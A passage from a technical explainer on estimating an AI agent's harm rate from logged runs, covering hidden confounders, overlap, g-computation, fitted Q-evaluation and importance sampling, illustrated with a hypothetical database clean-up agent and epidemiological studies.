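| 2 | 9.8% to 19.5% | 2.78% to 3.75% |
| 4 | 8.1% to 32.5% | 2.61% to 5.05% |
| Truth | 10% | 2.80% |

Even 5.05% is well below the logged agent's harm rate of 9.8% in this variant, so the evaluator can still conclude that the correction helps. The narrower claim that asking is better than pushing on is less certain. If the evaluator bounds the two actions separately, they can be sure of it only up to a Γ of about 2.15, where the highest possible harm rate after asking and the lowest possible harm rate after pushing on both equal 20.5%. Namkoong and colleagues recommend reporting this threshold, which they call the *design sensitivity*, so that readers can judge whether a hidden cause that strong is plausible.

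An evaluator has to use knowledge from outside the log to choose Γ, the limit on how far a hidden cause can shift the odds of an action. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, stress that observational data cannot test this limit, and suggest comparing the hidden cause with recorded ones. For example, an evaluator could measure how far a logged error message shifts the odds of asking, and then consider whether an unlogged alarm would shift them more. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an estimate with a narrow range as trustworthy despite hidden causes, which is too generous if the range is narrow only because the evaluator chose a small Γ.

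### Long runs make hidden causes worse

Namkoong and colleagues give a simple example of how the bias accumulates over a run. Restated in terms of harm, half of all jobs end badly whatever the agent does. A hidden cue makes the agent slightly more cautious in those jobs, so it asks at 59% of decisions there and at 41% in the others (Γ = 2 in their definition). Among runs in which it asked at the first decision, 59% end in harm. Among runs in which it asked at all of the first ten, 97% do. An evaluator would conclude that an agent that always asks causes harm almost every time, although its true harm rate is 50%, the same as any other agent's.

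They conclude that estimates from logs are almost always unreliable when a hidden cause can influence every decision, and their method assumes that it influences only one. In a simulation of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, unrecorded illnesses affected only the first choice about antibiotics. The method could support the conclusion that early antibiotics were better up to Γ = 5.6, whereas a simpler bound could no longer support it at 1.75. An agent's log might resemble this case if a person used private knowledge to set up each job and the agent then worked only from logged inputs. But they found that weak overlap became a problem beyond about 10 steps.

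*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had reached a more optimistic conclusion, deriving useful bounds even for runs with no end. Bruns-Smith traced the disagreement to whether the hidden cause changes independently at every step or persists. In one test problem, where higher scores are better, the ordinary estimate was 0.70. The guaranteed minimum was 0.40 for a cause that changes at each step and 0.03 for one that may persist, even though the hidden cause affected only one decision in both cases. The two bounds define Γ differently, but when Bruns-Smith set Γ to the same value in both, the bound for a cause that may persist remained unusable in two of the four test problems. The bounds for a cause that changes at each step also widened as the horizon grew.

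Agents probably face the harder case more often. A brief network fault may come and go independently, but a fragile server or an operator's private instruction lasts for the whole job.

### Recovering a hidden state from its traces

The one advantage of persistence is that a lasting hidden state leaves traces before and after each action. Tennenholtz and colleagues use these traces as two noisy measurements of the state. If the log omits the alarm but includes the server's error counts before and after the agent's decision, an analyst may be able to infer from the relation between the counts how the hidden state affected both the action and the outcome.

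The method needs at least as many possible observations as hidden states, and the earlier observation must be informative enough about the later one. With two of each, it is enough that the later observation depends on the earlier one, whatever the action. The condition fails when the hidden state is drawn afresh at each step, which is where Bruns-Smith's bounds work best. In the method's basic model, the logged decision-maker acts on the hidden state alone. A second, "decoupled" model suits a language-model agent better because the decision-maker can also use recorded information.

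In a simulated medical environment, the decoupled method stayed accurate as the hidden cause grew stronger, while ordinary reweighting of the log eventually selected the wrong policy. That test used ten million runs of only four steps each, with two binary features for each kind of variable. The researchers also searched for an environment that would expose the method's weaknesses, and there it became unstable when the two views were nearly uninformative. These results give little reason to expect the method to work unchanged on thousands of words of terminal output.

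Hidden parts of the environment make evaluation harder even when the logged agent acts only on recorded information. Hu and Wager (2021), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability*, prove that this case is strictly harder than one with a fully visible state, but strictly easier than one with no assumptions about how the environment works. Zhang and Jiang show that when the corrected agent's actions depend on its whole history, as a language model's do, no method that queries the agent only on logged histories can guarantee a good estimate from a reasonable amount of data. A method that fits a model of the environment and queries the agent on simulated histories can succeed if either each observation reveals enough about the hidden state or the logged agent ignores its past. They suspect that the problem is intractable when neither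 condition holds.

### Actions the logged agent never takes

Complete logging does nothing for overlap. If the logged agent had never checked its target, the log would still show how often harm follows in sound and damaged systems, but not how often a check leaves damage. Call that unknown probability p. The corrected agent's harm rate is

p × 0.10 + (1 − p) × 0.02 = 0.02 + 0.08p,

which can be anything from 2% to 10%, even with an infinite log. This range also assumes that checking affects harm only through the system's state. Without that assumption, the harm rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

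*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) splits the estimate into a part that the log determines and a part that it doesn't. Suppose the new agent checks only half the time and always asks about damage. The half without checks contributes 0.5 × 6% = 3%, and the other half contributes between 1% and 5%, so the harm rate lies between 4% and 8%.

Further knowledge can narrow the range. If checking never makes damage more likely than skipping does, p is at most 0.5 and the corrected agent's harm rate is at most 6%. Khan and colleagues assume that similar cases have similar outcomes. For example, if the logged agent checked only on servers with up to 100 tables, damage followed 10% of those checks, and the damage rate after checking changes by at most one percentage point for every 10 tables, then the rate at 200 tables is at most 20%. This puts the corrected agent's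 harm rate between 2% and 3.6%. The one-point limit needs justification, however, and it is much less clear how to measure the distance between two conversations than between two table counts.

*DOLCE* (2025) describes another response, which is to evaluate a different agent that the log does cover. We can use a log without checks to calculate exactly how an agent that skips checks but always asks would perform (6%). That may be worth knowing, but it doesn't answer the original question.

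Temperature controls how random a model's choices are. At temperature zero, the model always takes its most probable choice, so each action has a probability of 1 or 0. Overlap then fails at every history where the two agents would choose differently. *Causal Inference* similarly notes that the analysis becomes impossible when doctors' records perfectly predict treatment.

At higher temperatures, an action can be missing from the log by chance. An action with a 1 in 50,000 chance of being chosen at the start of each run would be missing from 82% of logs with 10,000 runs. It would eventually appear with more runs, whereas an action with a probability of zero never would. An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can distinguish the two cases.

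When nobody knows these probabilities, logging more variables has a drawback. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, show that extra variables make hidden causes less likely but overlap harder to satisfy, because the variables together may predict the action almost perfectly. If each of two actions always has a probability of at least η, no classifier can predict the choice correctly more than 1 − η of the time. So if a classifier correctly predicts 99% of the logged agent's checks and skips, some actions were probably very rare in some situations.

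Developers can create overlap in advance by adding randomness. Khan and colleagues note that trying every action at random may be unethical or too expensive when the stakes are high, but evaluating a correction usually requires taking only the safe actions more often. Making the clean-up agent check its target in a random 5% of runs would add little overhead and give 500 examples in a log of 10,000 runs.

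### Runs missing from the log

Companies often keep failed runs and delete routine successes. Suppose the company stores every harmful clean-up run but only a random tenth of the harmless ones. The same calculation that gave 2.8% now gives about 25%. If the company recorded the deletion rule, the evaluator can count each stored harmless run ten times and recover the right answer. If it stored only harmful runs, every action in the log is followed by harm, and no weighting can make up for the missing harmless runs.

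The deletion rule may also be unknown or depend on human choices. *Estimation of marginal structural models under irregular visits and unmeasured confounder* extends the conditions to clinic visits that may not take place. A recorded visit must have some chance of occurring after any history, and whether the visit happens must be unrelated to later outcomes once the analysis accounts for the history and the modelled hidden factor.

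In Ozolcer and Bae (2025), *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, seven people used a language-model health coach and rated 280 of its 350 responses. The researchers could partly predict which responses would get a rating, and they used a fitted model to correct for this. They also had to reconstruct the coach's action probabilities from the log. By a standard calibration measure, their estimates of how often it would use a tool were off by about 16 percentage points on average. They do not claim that their estimates for whole conversations are unbiased.

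### Runs that affect one another

The notation Y(a_1, …, a_T) assumes that a run's outcome depends only on its own actions. Namkoong and colleagues state this as an assumption that episodes do not affect one another. The assumption fails when many agents edit one codebase, because each agent works with code that contains the others' mistakes.

Suppose that half of the damage after a check comes from faults left behind by earlier runs that skipped the check. A single corrected run among the logged agent's runs would still leave damage 10% of the time and have a harm rate of 2.8%. If the corrected agent handled every job, those faults would disappear, and damage would fall to 5% and the harm rate to 2.4%. The log supports only the first estimate, but a company that plans to replace the agent everywhere needs the second.

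In a market, logs can instead lead to an underestimate of harm. A trading agent that sells when prices fall may do little harm on its own, but a thousand copies could sell at the same moment and drive prices down further. Logs from a period with one such agent contain no example of this.

An evaluator can restore the assumption by treating everything that shares a codebase or market as a single run. If the 10,000 clean-up jobs ran on 50 separate servers, with 200 jobs on each, the log contains only 50 independent runs, each with a horizon of 400 decisions instead of two.

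## How does g-computation reconstruct what would have followed?

The calculation that gave 2.8% from the clean-up log is a simple case of *g-computation*, a method James Robins published in 1986. It combines the environment's responses from the log with the corrected agent's decisions to calculate what would have happened. Robins needed it for variables like the state of the clean-up system, which the agent's first action affects and which then influences its second. Epidemiologists call such a variable a time-varying confounder affected by past treatment. Ordinary adjustment gives a biased estimate whether the evaluator includes the variable or leaves it out.

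### Healthy workers and damaged systems

*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) traces the problem partly to Robins's work as a doctor, when he helped to found a clinic for occupational diseases. Workers in poor health tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure to the chemicals they worked with. The people with the longest exposure are therefore the ones who stayed well enough to keep working, so a dangerous chemical can look harmless. Comparing only workers with the same employment status doesn't solve this, because if the chemical makes people ill enough to leave, the comparison removes part of the harm it should measure. In *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, Robins reanalysed the deaths of copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic and found an increase in deaths overall and from lung cancer that standard methods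 had missed.

Both errors can occur with the clean-up log. Suppose an evaluator holds the state fixed by looking only at damaged systems where the agent asked a person. Harm follows in 10% of these runs whether or not the agent had checked its target. In damaged systems where the agent continued without asking, the rate is 40% either way, and in sound systems it is 2%. Checking appears useless in these comparisons because it helps only by making damage less common.

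Ignoring the state distorts the estimated effect of the second action instead. In the log, harm follows 8.3% of the runs in which the agent asked and 12.9% of those in which it pushed on, so asking seems to lower the harm rate by 4.6 percentage points. But the agent asked mostly when the system was already damaged, which was the case in 78% of the runs in which it asked and 29% of the others. With the logged mix of systems, the harm rate would be 5.36% if the agent always asked and 17.96% if it always pushed on, so the real difference is 12.6 points.

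Averaging the outcomes of only those logged runs that match the corrected agent at both decisions gives 2.47%, which is too low. The logged agent makes the corrected agent's choice in 90% of sound systems but only 50% of damaged ones, so the matching runs contain too few damaged systems. *Causal Inference* notes that when a treatment plan reacts to the patient's state, this simple average is right only if treatment was assigned at random with probability 1/2 wherever the plan depends on that state.

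In *An Introduction to G Methods* (2017), Naimi, Cole and Kennedy analyze invented data on a million HIV patients who may receive treatment twice. The amount of virus in the blood, measured between the two rounds, depends on the first treatment and influences the second. Treating a patient both times raises the count of CD4 immune cells by 50.0 compared with never treating. G-computation gives this same 50.0, while a regression gives 60.9 if it ignores the virus level and 42.6 if it adjusts for it.

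### Deriving the formula

According to Richardson and Rotnitzky, Robins viewed a study with two treatments as a set of nested randomised trials. In the clean-up job, the first trial compares checking with skipping. The first action and the resulting state then divide the runs into four groups, and each group has its own trial comparing asking with pushing on. If there is no hidden common cause, the logged agent's choice in each trial is as good as random.

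Let Y(cor) be the outcome a run would have with the corrected agent in charge, S the state of the system, and cor(s) the corrected agent's second action in state s.

1. The runs in which the logged agent checked are a fair sample of all jobs, so E[Y(cor)] = E[Y(cor) | check].
2. Splitting these runs by state gives Σ_s P(S = s | check) × E[Y(cor) | check, s].
3. Within each state, the second choice is also as good as random. The evaluator can therefore look only at the runs in which the logged agent chose cor(s), and overlap guarantees that such runs exist.
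4. In those runs, both actions are the ones the corrected agent would have taken, so by consistency the logged outcome Y is Y(cor).

Together, these steps give the *g-formula* for this job:

H(cor) = Σ_s P(s | check) × E[Y | check, s, cor(s)] = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 2.8%.

For a run with T decisions, it becomes

H(π_cor) = Σ P(o_1) × π_cor(a_1 | h_1) × P(o_2 | h_1, a_1) × π_cor(a_2 | h_2) × … × E[Y | h_T, a_T],

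where the sum covers every possible run. The logged agent's harm rate has the same form, with π_log in place of π_cor. The g-formula changes only those factors and leaves the environment's probabilities alone.

A real log is finite, so the evaluator has to estimate these probabilities. Of the 10,000 clean-up runs, only about 100 contain a check, a damaged system and a question to a person. Using only the runs with a check gives a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points and a 95% range of roughly 1.9% to 3.7%. If the evaluator assumes that checking affects harm only through the system's state, they can also use the runs without a check, which reduces the standard error to about 0.19 points and narrows the range to 2.4% to 3.2%. The assumption is true in this example. In real applications, much of g-computation's precision comes from assumptions like this, and its estimates are biased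 when those assumptions are wrong.

### Simulating forward

With two states, anyone can write out the sum. With dozens of variables there are too many possible runs, so, as *G-formula with multiple imputation for causal inference with incomplete data* explains, software usually simulates a large sample of them. For an agent, the procedure is:

1. Fit a model that predicts each observation from the history and the latest action, and another that predicts harm from the complete run.
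2. Draw a starting situation from the log.
3. Let the corrected agent choose an action, draw the next observation from the fitted model, and add both to the history.
4. Repeat step 3 until the run ends, then predict its chance of harm.
5. Do this many times and average the predictions.

In 10,000 simulated clean-up runs, the corrected agent checks every time and finds about 1,000 damaged systems. It asks in all of those runs, and about 100 of them are harmful. The 9,000 runs with sound systems add another 180 harmful runs. To measure the uncertainty, the evaluator repeats the whole procedure a few hundred times, each time with a new log drawn at random from the old one.

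### Working backward

The second algorithm doesn't simulate any observations. It begins at the last decision and replaces one action at a time.

1. Fit a model Q_T(h, a) that predicts harm from the history before the last decision and the action taken there.
2. For every logged run, calculate the prediction for the corrected agent's last action: V_T(h) = Σ_a π_cor(a | h) × Q_T(h, a).
3. Fit a model Q_{T−1} that predicts V_T from the history and action one decision earlier, and average it over the corrected agent's choices to get V_{T−1}.
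4. Continue to the first decision, then average V_1 over the starting situations in the log.

In the clean-up job, step 2 assigns a predicted harm of 10% to every run with a damaged system and 2% to every other run, whatever the logged agent did next. Step 3 then averages these predictions separately for runs where the agent checked and runs where it skipped the check.

| State after the first action | Predicted harm, corrected second action | Runs after a check | Runs after a skip |
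|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged | 10% | 200 | 4,000 |
| Sound | 2% | 1,800 | 4,000 |
| Average prediction | | **2.8%** | **6.0%** |

The corrected agent always checks, so its harm rate is 2.8%.

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this procedure *fitted Q-evaluation*. They usually write Q(h, a) for the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation h and following a given policy from then on. The regressions are the same with harm in place of reward. If harm can occur at any step, the evaluator adds the harm at the current step to the harm predicted for later steps. Many versions fit one Q function for all steps, which assumes that the current situation contains everything important about the past. Richardson and Rotnitzky note that in 1989 Robins, unaware of Richard Bellman's work from the 1950s, reinvented dynamic programming, which similarly solves a sequence of decisions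 from last to first. He expected it to be of only theoretical interest for finding the best treatment plans in epidemiological data, because the estimation was so difficult.

The backward form relies on fewer models being correct, because it predicts a single number and never has to generate a realistic status report. However, it queries the corrected agent only on logged histories, so Zhang and Jiang's negative result about such methods applies to it. The forward form queries the agent on simulated histories instead.

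### Heart attacks in Tromsø

*Intervening on risk factors for coronary heart disease* (Taubman, Robins and colleagues, 2009), a study of American nurses, was the first large-scale use of the forward algorithm in epidemiology. The nurses' 20-year risk of heart disease was 3.50%. The researchers estimated that it would have been 1.89% if all the nurses had avoided smoking, exercised more, eaten better, drunk moderately and weighed less.

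A later Norwegian study with a similar design, *Hypothetical interventions and risk of myocardial infarction in a general population* (Wilsgaard, Vangen-Lønne and colleagues, 2020), used data on 14,965 residents of Tromsø aged 25 to 69, who had 963 heart attacks over 19 years. Health examinations in 1994–95, 2001 and 2007–08 recorded smoking, weight, cholesterol, blood pressure and other risk factors, although only 58% of participants attended at least one of the later two. Cholesterol has the same double role as the state of the clean-up system, because weight loss lowers it and an analysis of long-term weight loss also has to account for its earlier levels.

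The researchers fitted regressions for each risk factor, for heart attacks and for other deaths. The simulation started from each person's real measurements and predicted the next ones. It then replaced any value the intervention would have changed, for example by reducing high blood pressure to 140, and used the new values to predict heart attacks, deaths and the next set of measurements. Without an intervention, the simulated risk of a heart attack was 7.48%, close to the observed 7.64%.

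Six moderate interventions together, including a fifth of smokers quitting, lowered the simulated risk to 5.21% (95% interval 4.40% to 6.04%). This is a reduction of 2.26 percentage points, less than the 2.66 points obtained by simulating each intervention separately and adding the reductions. The effects overlap, as they do for the two repairs to the clean-up agent, and simulating all the changes at once automatically accounts for the overlap.

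A more intensive set, in which all smokers gave up and everyone reached strict targets for weight, cholesterol and blood pressure, reduced the risk by 70%. This estimate is less trustworthy because the simulation had to change something for 93% of people in an average six-year period. Few participants can have lived as the intervention requires, so the prediction must come largely from the shape of the regression equations. The published interval of 60% to 78% covers chance variation in who took part, but not the possibility that the equations are wrong. Reducing someone's cholesterol to a target is also ambiguous, since a drug and a diet might have different effects, whereas an agent's actions are usually better defined.

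Models fill gaps in an agent's log in the same way. Suppose the logged clean-up agent had never asked in a damaged system. An evaluator might fit a model in which damage adds a fixed amount of risk and asking subtracts a fixed amount. All the data on asking would come from sound systems, where asking makes no difference, so the model would predict 40% harm in damaged systems whether or not the agent asked. The estimate for the corrected agent would be 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 5.8%. The software would report this figure without warning that the log is compatible with anything from 1.8% to 11.8%.

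### When a faulty simulation matches the log

Wilsgaard and colleagues first ran their simulation without any intervention, which epidemiologists call the *natural course*, and compared the result with the real data. For an agent, the evaluator simulates the same agent that produced the log and checks that the result matches the log.

Lu, Picciotto and colleagues tested how much this check can detect in *Evaluating natural course performance in parametric g-formula* (2024). They fitted 20 sets of models to the records of 9,288 car workers and estimated how a limit on exposure to metalworking fluids would affect deaths from heart disease. In 17 of the 20 sets, the simulated death rate matched the real one well. Yet across all 20 sets, the estimated effect ranged from 8% fewer deaths to 4% more. The sets that also reproduced the workers' exposure and employment over time gave much closer estimates,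 from 2% to 4% fewer deaths by age 60. They also reviewed 86 published studies, of which only 25 reported the comparison for every variable at every time.

They also tried choosing the models by the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for statistical fit. The set with the best total score produced the worst simulation. The score measures how well each model predicts the next value from real past values, but in a simulation the models have to use their own earlier predictions.

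A model can match every overall average in the log and still have a serious fault. For example, a model of the clean-up job might ignore the first action and predict damage in 42% of runs. It would exactly reproduce the logged agent's checking rate, share of damaged systems and harm rate of 11.66%. But for the corrected agent it would give a harm rate of 5.36%, the same wrong answer as static replay of the second decision. To find the fault, the evaluator has to compare damage only in runs where the agent checked first, which is 42% in the simulation and 10% in the log. In general, comparisons are most useful in situations where the two agents behave differently.

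### The g-null paradox

Some combinations of models cannot be correct. Suppose an agent reads some number of files, a, before it acts. Reading makes a warning more likely to appear but has no effect on harm, so the true harm rate is the same for every a. Busy servers, which the log does not identify, produce more warnings and suffer more harm. The logged agent doesn't know which servers are busy, so the log still meets the conditions for g-computation.

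An evaluator might model harm as a straight-line function of a and the warning, and the chance of a warning with the usual S-shaped logistic curve. Leaving out the second action, the g-formula then gives

H(a) = θ_0 + θ_1 × logistic(β_0 + β_1 a) + θ_2 a.

For H to be flat, the straight line would have to cancel the S-shaped curve for every a, which is impossible unless θ_1 or β_1 is zero. But warnings are associated with harm in the log, so θ_1 isn't zero, and reading produces warnings, so β_1 isn't zero either. The models therefore imply that reading affects harm when it doesn't, and with enough data a statistical test will almost certainly detect this false effect. Robins and Larry Wasserman described this problem, the *g-null paradox*, in 1997. If the agent could read only exactly 10 files or exactly 50, the line could cancel the curve at those two points, but only by coincidence.

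Researchers often dismissed the paradox when they had good reason to believe that a treatment worked, or when they found no effect. *Revisiting the g-null paradox* (McGrath, Young and Hernán, 2021) shows that the same contradiction can arise when some of the treatments do have an effect. The paper treats the contradiction as one case of a general problem, the use of models too simple for the data, and measures how large the resulting error can be. Each simulated study had 10,000 people and an outcome that averaged 500 whatever the treatment. The table gives the average false effect for a treatment with a continuous dose, and how often the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect of zero.

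| Time points | Simplest models: false effect | Interval contains zero | Most flexible models: false effect | Interval contains zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2 | 1% | 0.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 48.7 | 0% | −5.5 | 91% |
| 10 | 50.4 | 0% | −13.5 | 73% |

When people either took the treatment or did not, the most flexible models gave false effects of less than 5 at every length. That is mildly reassuring for agents, which mostly choose between distinct actions. But these models used ten past values of a single yes-or-no variable, far less information than an agent gets from one tool output.

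McGrath and colleagues doubt that machine learning is a reasonable solution. They cite simulations in which g-computation and similar methods did worse with machine learning than with ordinary regressions. A flexible model whose errors are spread over thousands of predictions can still give a biased estimate of the one average the evaluator needs.

### Long runs and text

Errors also accumulate with the number of steps. Suppose the corrected agent has a 1% chance of doing lasting damage to a system at each step, but a fitted model estimates the chance as 1.5%. In the forward simulation, the share of damaged systems is too high by 0.5 percentage points after one step, 4.5 after 10 and 14.5 after 100. In the backward form, each regression is fitted to the predictions of the one before, so an error in the regression for the last decision affects the estimates for all earlier decisions. If each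 of 100 regressions added an error of only 0.1 points in the same direction, the estimate would be off by 10 points, more than three times the corrected agent's true harm rate in the clean-up job.

Text makes all these models harder to fit. The clean-up system's state is a single yes or no, so the evaluator can calculate a separate average for each combination of state and action, which also rules out the g-null paradox. But real terminal output almost never repeats. Even if an agent had only five possible actions and saw only ten kinds of observation, there would be about 10¹⁷ possible histories after ten steps. For text, the forward form therefore needs a model that can write plausible tool outputs, like the one Liu and colleagues train.

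The evaluator could reduce each history to a short summary, such as whether the last report mentioned missing tables. But anything the summary omits can act as a hidden common cause, even if it is in the log. In the variant of the clean-up job with an alarm, an evaluator who records the alarm but leaves it out of the summary gets 3.1% instead of 2.8%, just as if nobody had recorded it.

A language model could predict harm directly from the full history, without a handmade summary. But it would still have to learn from the logged outcomes, and only about ten runs in the clean-up log combine a check, a damaged system, a question to a person and harm.

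## How does importance sampling reweight old runs, and why does it fail on long ones?

Unlike g-computation, *importance sampling* doesn't need a fitted model of the environment's responses or of later harm. It keeps the logged runs and their real outcomes but counts some runs several times and others not at all, so that the weighted log resembles the runs the corrected agent would have produced. The evaluator only needs to know how probable each logged action was under both agents. This works well on short runs, but on long ones the weights become so uneven that almost the whole estimate can come from a single run.

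### Why the environment cancels out

As in the g-formula, the probability of one complete run under a policy π is a product of the environment's responses and the agent's choices:

p_π(run) = P(o_1) × π(a_1 | h_1) × P(o_2 | h_1, a_1) × π(a_2 | h_2) × … × P(Y | h_T, a_T).

The evaluator doesn't know the environment's factors, which are marked P. But a server responds to a command in the same way whichever agent sent it, so these factors are identical for both agents. They cancel when the evaluator divides one agent's probability by the other's, which leaves the *importance weight*:

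w = p_cor(run) ÷ p_log(run) = [π_cor(a_1 | h_1) ÷ π_log(a_1 | h_1)] × … × [π_cor(a_T | h_T) ÷ π_log(a_T | h_T)].

The average of w × Y over the logged runs then estimates the corrected agent's harm rate, because

E_log[w × Y] = Σ p_log(run) × [p_cor(run) ÷ p_log(run)] × Y = Σ p_cor(run) × Y = H(cor).

If overlap fails, some of the corrected agent's runs have p_log = 0 and drop out of the sum. If a hidden common cause influenced the logged agent, π_log(a | h) is not the probability with which it chose a in that run, and the weight is wrong. The derivation holds for histories of any complexity, so the evaluator can use pages of terminal output without summarizing them.

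### The clean-up job, reweighted

The corrected agent's choices are deterministic, so a logged run that differs from them at either decision has a weight of zero. A matching run has a weight of 1 divided by the logged agent's probability of making the same two choices. The weight is 1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.5) = 10 when the agent checked, found damage and asked, and 1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 5.56 when it checked, found a sound system and pushed on.

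| Logged run | Runs per 1,000 | Weight | Harmful runs | Harmful runs × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks, damaged, asks | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Checks, sound, pushes on | 162 | 5.56 | 3.2 | 18 |
| All others | 828 | 0 | 112.4 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 116.6 | **28** |

The estimate averages 28 in 1,000, or 2.8%, which is the true rate. The unweighted average of the 172 matching runs was lower, at 2.47%, because they included too few damaged systems. The larger weight of 10 corrects for that shortage.

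The estimate from a single log can still be far off. Of about 117 harmful runs in the log, only about four affect the estimate. In 37% of logs of this size, no matching run with a damaged system ends in harm, and the estimate then averages about 1.8%. The variance of w × Y is E[w²Y] − H² = 0.2 − 0.028² = 0.199 per run, about 7.3 times the 0.027 for a live run of the corrected agent. With 1,000 logged runs, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for 1,000 live runs.

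The *effective sample size* expresses this loss as a number of unweighted runs. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, gives the usual formula, which works out here as

(Σw)² ÷ Σw² = 1,000² ÷ (10 × 10² + 162 × 5.56²) = 1,000,000 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 167.

The effective sample size is a little below 172 because the weights are unequal. The formula doesn't account for outcomes, and harm is more common among the runs with the larger weight, so the log's estimate is less precise than that figure suggests. Its standard error is about what 137 live runs would give.

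### Two ways to tame the weights

When a log records harm as it occurs, the evaluator can weight each harm by the decisions that came before it and ignore the later ones, which can't have caused it. These are *per-decision* weights. With y_t for the harm at step t, the estimate is the average over runs of

Σ_t w_{1:t} × y_t,

where w_{1:t} multiplies only the first t ratios. This adds no bias, because the later ratios average to 1 whatever has happened so far. It makes no difference in a single clean-up job, where harm comes only at the end. Suppose instead that each run consists of ten such jobs in a row and the evaluator wants the average number of harmful jobs per run. A harm in the first job then needs two ratios instead of twenty, and the variance of the whole estimate falls about elevenfold.

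*Self-normalised* weights, which researchers also call weighted importance sampling, do introduce a bias. The evaluator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs:

Ĥ = Σ(w × Y) ÷ Σw.

The result always lies between 0% and 100%. With ordinary weights, the estimate can exceed 100%. For example, in a log of five runs, one harmful run with a weight of 10 would produce a harm rate of 200%. The bias arises because the same random weights appear in both the numerator and the denominator. In 1,000 clean-up runs it is only about 0.003 percentage points, and it shrinks as the log grows.

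How much self-normalising improves precision depends on what the evaluator estimates. For the harm rate, it only reduces the variance from 7.3 to 7.1 times that of live runs. For the share of harmless runs, it reduces the variance about 25-fold, because ordinary weighting gives imprecise estimates of common outcomes. The ordinary estimates of the harmful and harmless shares don't have to add up to 100%, and with 1,000 clean-up runs their sum is typically off by about seven percentage points.

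### What happens as runs get longer

A run's weight is the product of the weights of its decisions. If a run contains several clean-up jobs, each with the same probabilities as the original example, the run's average squared weight is likewise the product of the jobs' average squared weights.

| Jobs in a run | Decisions | Logged runs per matching run | Mean squared weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
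| 2 | 4 | 34 | 36 |
| 5 | 10 | 6,600 | 7,776 |
| 10 | 20 | 44 million | 60 million |

If each log held 10,000 of the ten-job runs, only about one log in 4,400 would contain a match. The ordinary estimate from any other log would be exactly 0%. A harmful match would have a weight of at least 28 million, giving an estimated harm rate of 280,000% or more. The estimator is still unbiased because these overestimates balance the zeros on average, but that doesn't help an evaluator with only one log. Even with per-decision weights, estimating the number of harmful jobs per run (0.28) with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 245 million runs.

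Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved a general rule for how large the log has to be. It uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average logarithm of the weight over the corrected agent's own runs:

D = E_cor[ln w].

With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, and each extra nat multiplies a weight by e, or about 2.72. The rule is that roughly e^D runs are both necessary and sufficient, provided that ln w doesn't vary too much among the corrected agent's runs. For one clean-up job,

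D = 0.1 × ln 10 + 0.9 × ln 5.56 = 1.77 nats,

and e^1.77 is about 6 runs. Ten jobs have 17.7 nats and need about 50 million. Read the other way round, a log of 10,000 runs can support a divergence of about ln 10,000 = 9.2 nats, or five clean-up jobs in a row. Self-normalised weights obey the same rule, so they don't escape the exponential growth.

Six runs are too few to measure a harm rate of 2.8%. Chatterjee and Diaconis's main theorem is about small absolute errors, and when harm is rare, even an estimate of zero has a small absolute error. For an estimate whose error is small relative to the true rate, they replace D with the divergence for the harmful runs alone. For one clean-up job, that divergence is 5.5 nats, which corresponds to about 245 runs. A log of roughly that size can be expected to contain one harmful match.

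Importance sampling can need thousands of runs even when the agents differ less sharply than the two in the clean-up job. One of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples translates into a run of 100 yes-or-no decisions, where the logged agent is cautious half the time and the corrected agent 70% of the time. The divergence is 8.2 nats, which implies a requirement of about 3,700 runs. This estimate is rough because ln w has a standard deviation of 3.9 nats among the corrected agent's runs, and the real number could be tens of times higher.

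### Agents that write text

A language model produces an action one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the action's probability is the product of its token probabilities. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, point out that small differences between two models can therefore accumulate and leave very little overlap, even within one response. If two models differ by an average of 0.01 nats per token, a run with 2,000 tokens of output has a divergence of 20 nats, and the rule requires 485 million runs.

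Liu and colleagues also found large log-ratios in real agents. On their four agent tasks, the largest log-ratio for a single run was between 18 and 35 nats, depending on the task, and their logs held only 256 to 744 runs. A log-ratio of 35 nats is a factor of 1.6 quadrillion. Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule uses the average log-ratio over the new agent's runs, not the largest, so e^35 is not the required sample size.

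A figure closer to that average comes from Zhu and colleagues, who compared a model before and after training on tasks in a computer terminal. Over the trained version's successful runs, the cumulative log-ratio rose to about 228 nats. At face value, this would require around 10⁹⁹ runs. Yet the trained version's individual actions were not especially improbable under the untrained version, with an average negative log-probability of 12.2, compared with 10.3 for the untrained version's own actions. The 228 nats also cover the models' private reasoning, so an evaluator who counted only visible actions would get a smaller number. That number would have to be smaller by a factor of about 25 for a log of 10,000 runs to be enough.

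The probabilities needed for reweighting are often missing. Many companies offer a model only through an interface that doesn't return them. A log is useful only if it records them along with the temperature and other sampling settings. Rerunning the old model on the logged text can recover some of this information, as Liu and colleagues did. But their logged agents had run at temperature zero, so the true probabilities were 1 or 0, and the recovered values were only substitutes for them. Several texts can also lead to the same executed command. The command's true probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those texts, and nobody can list them all.

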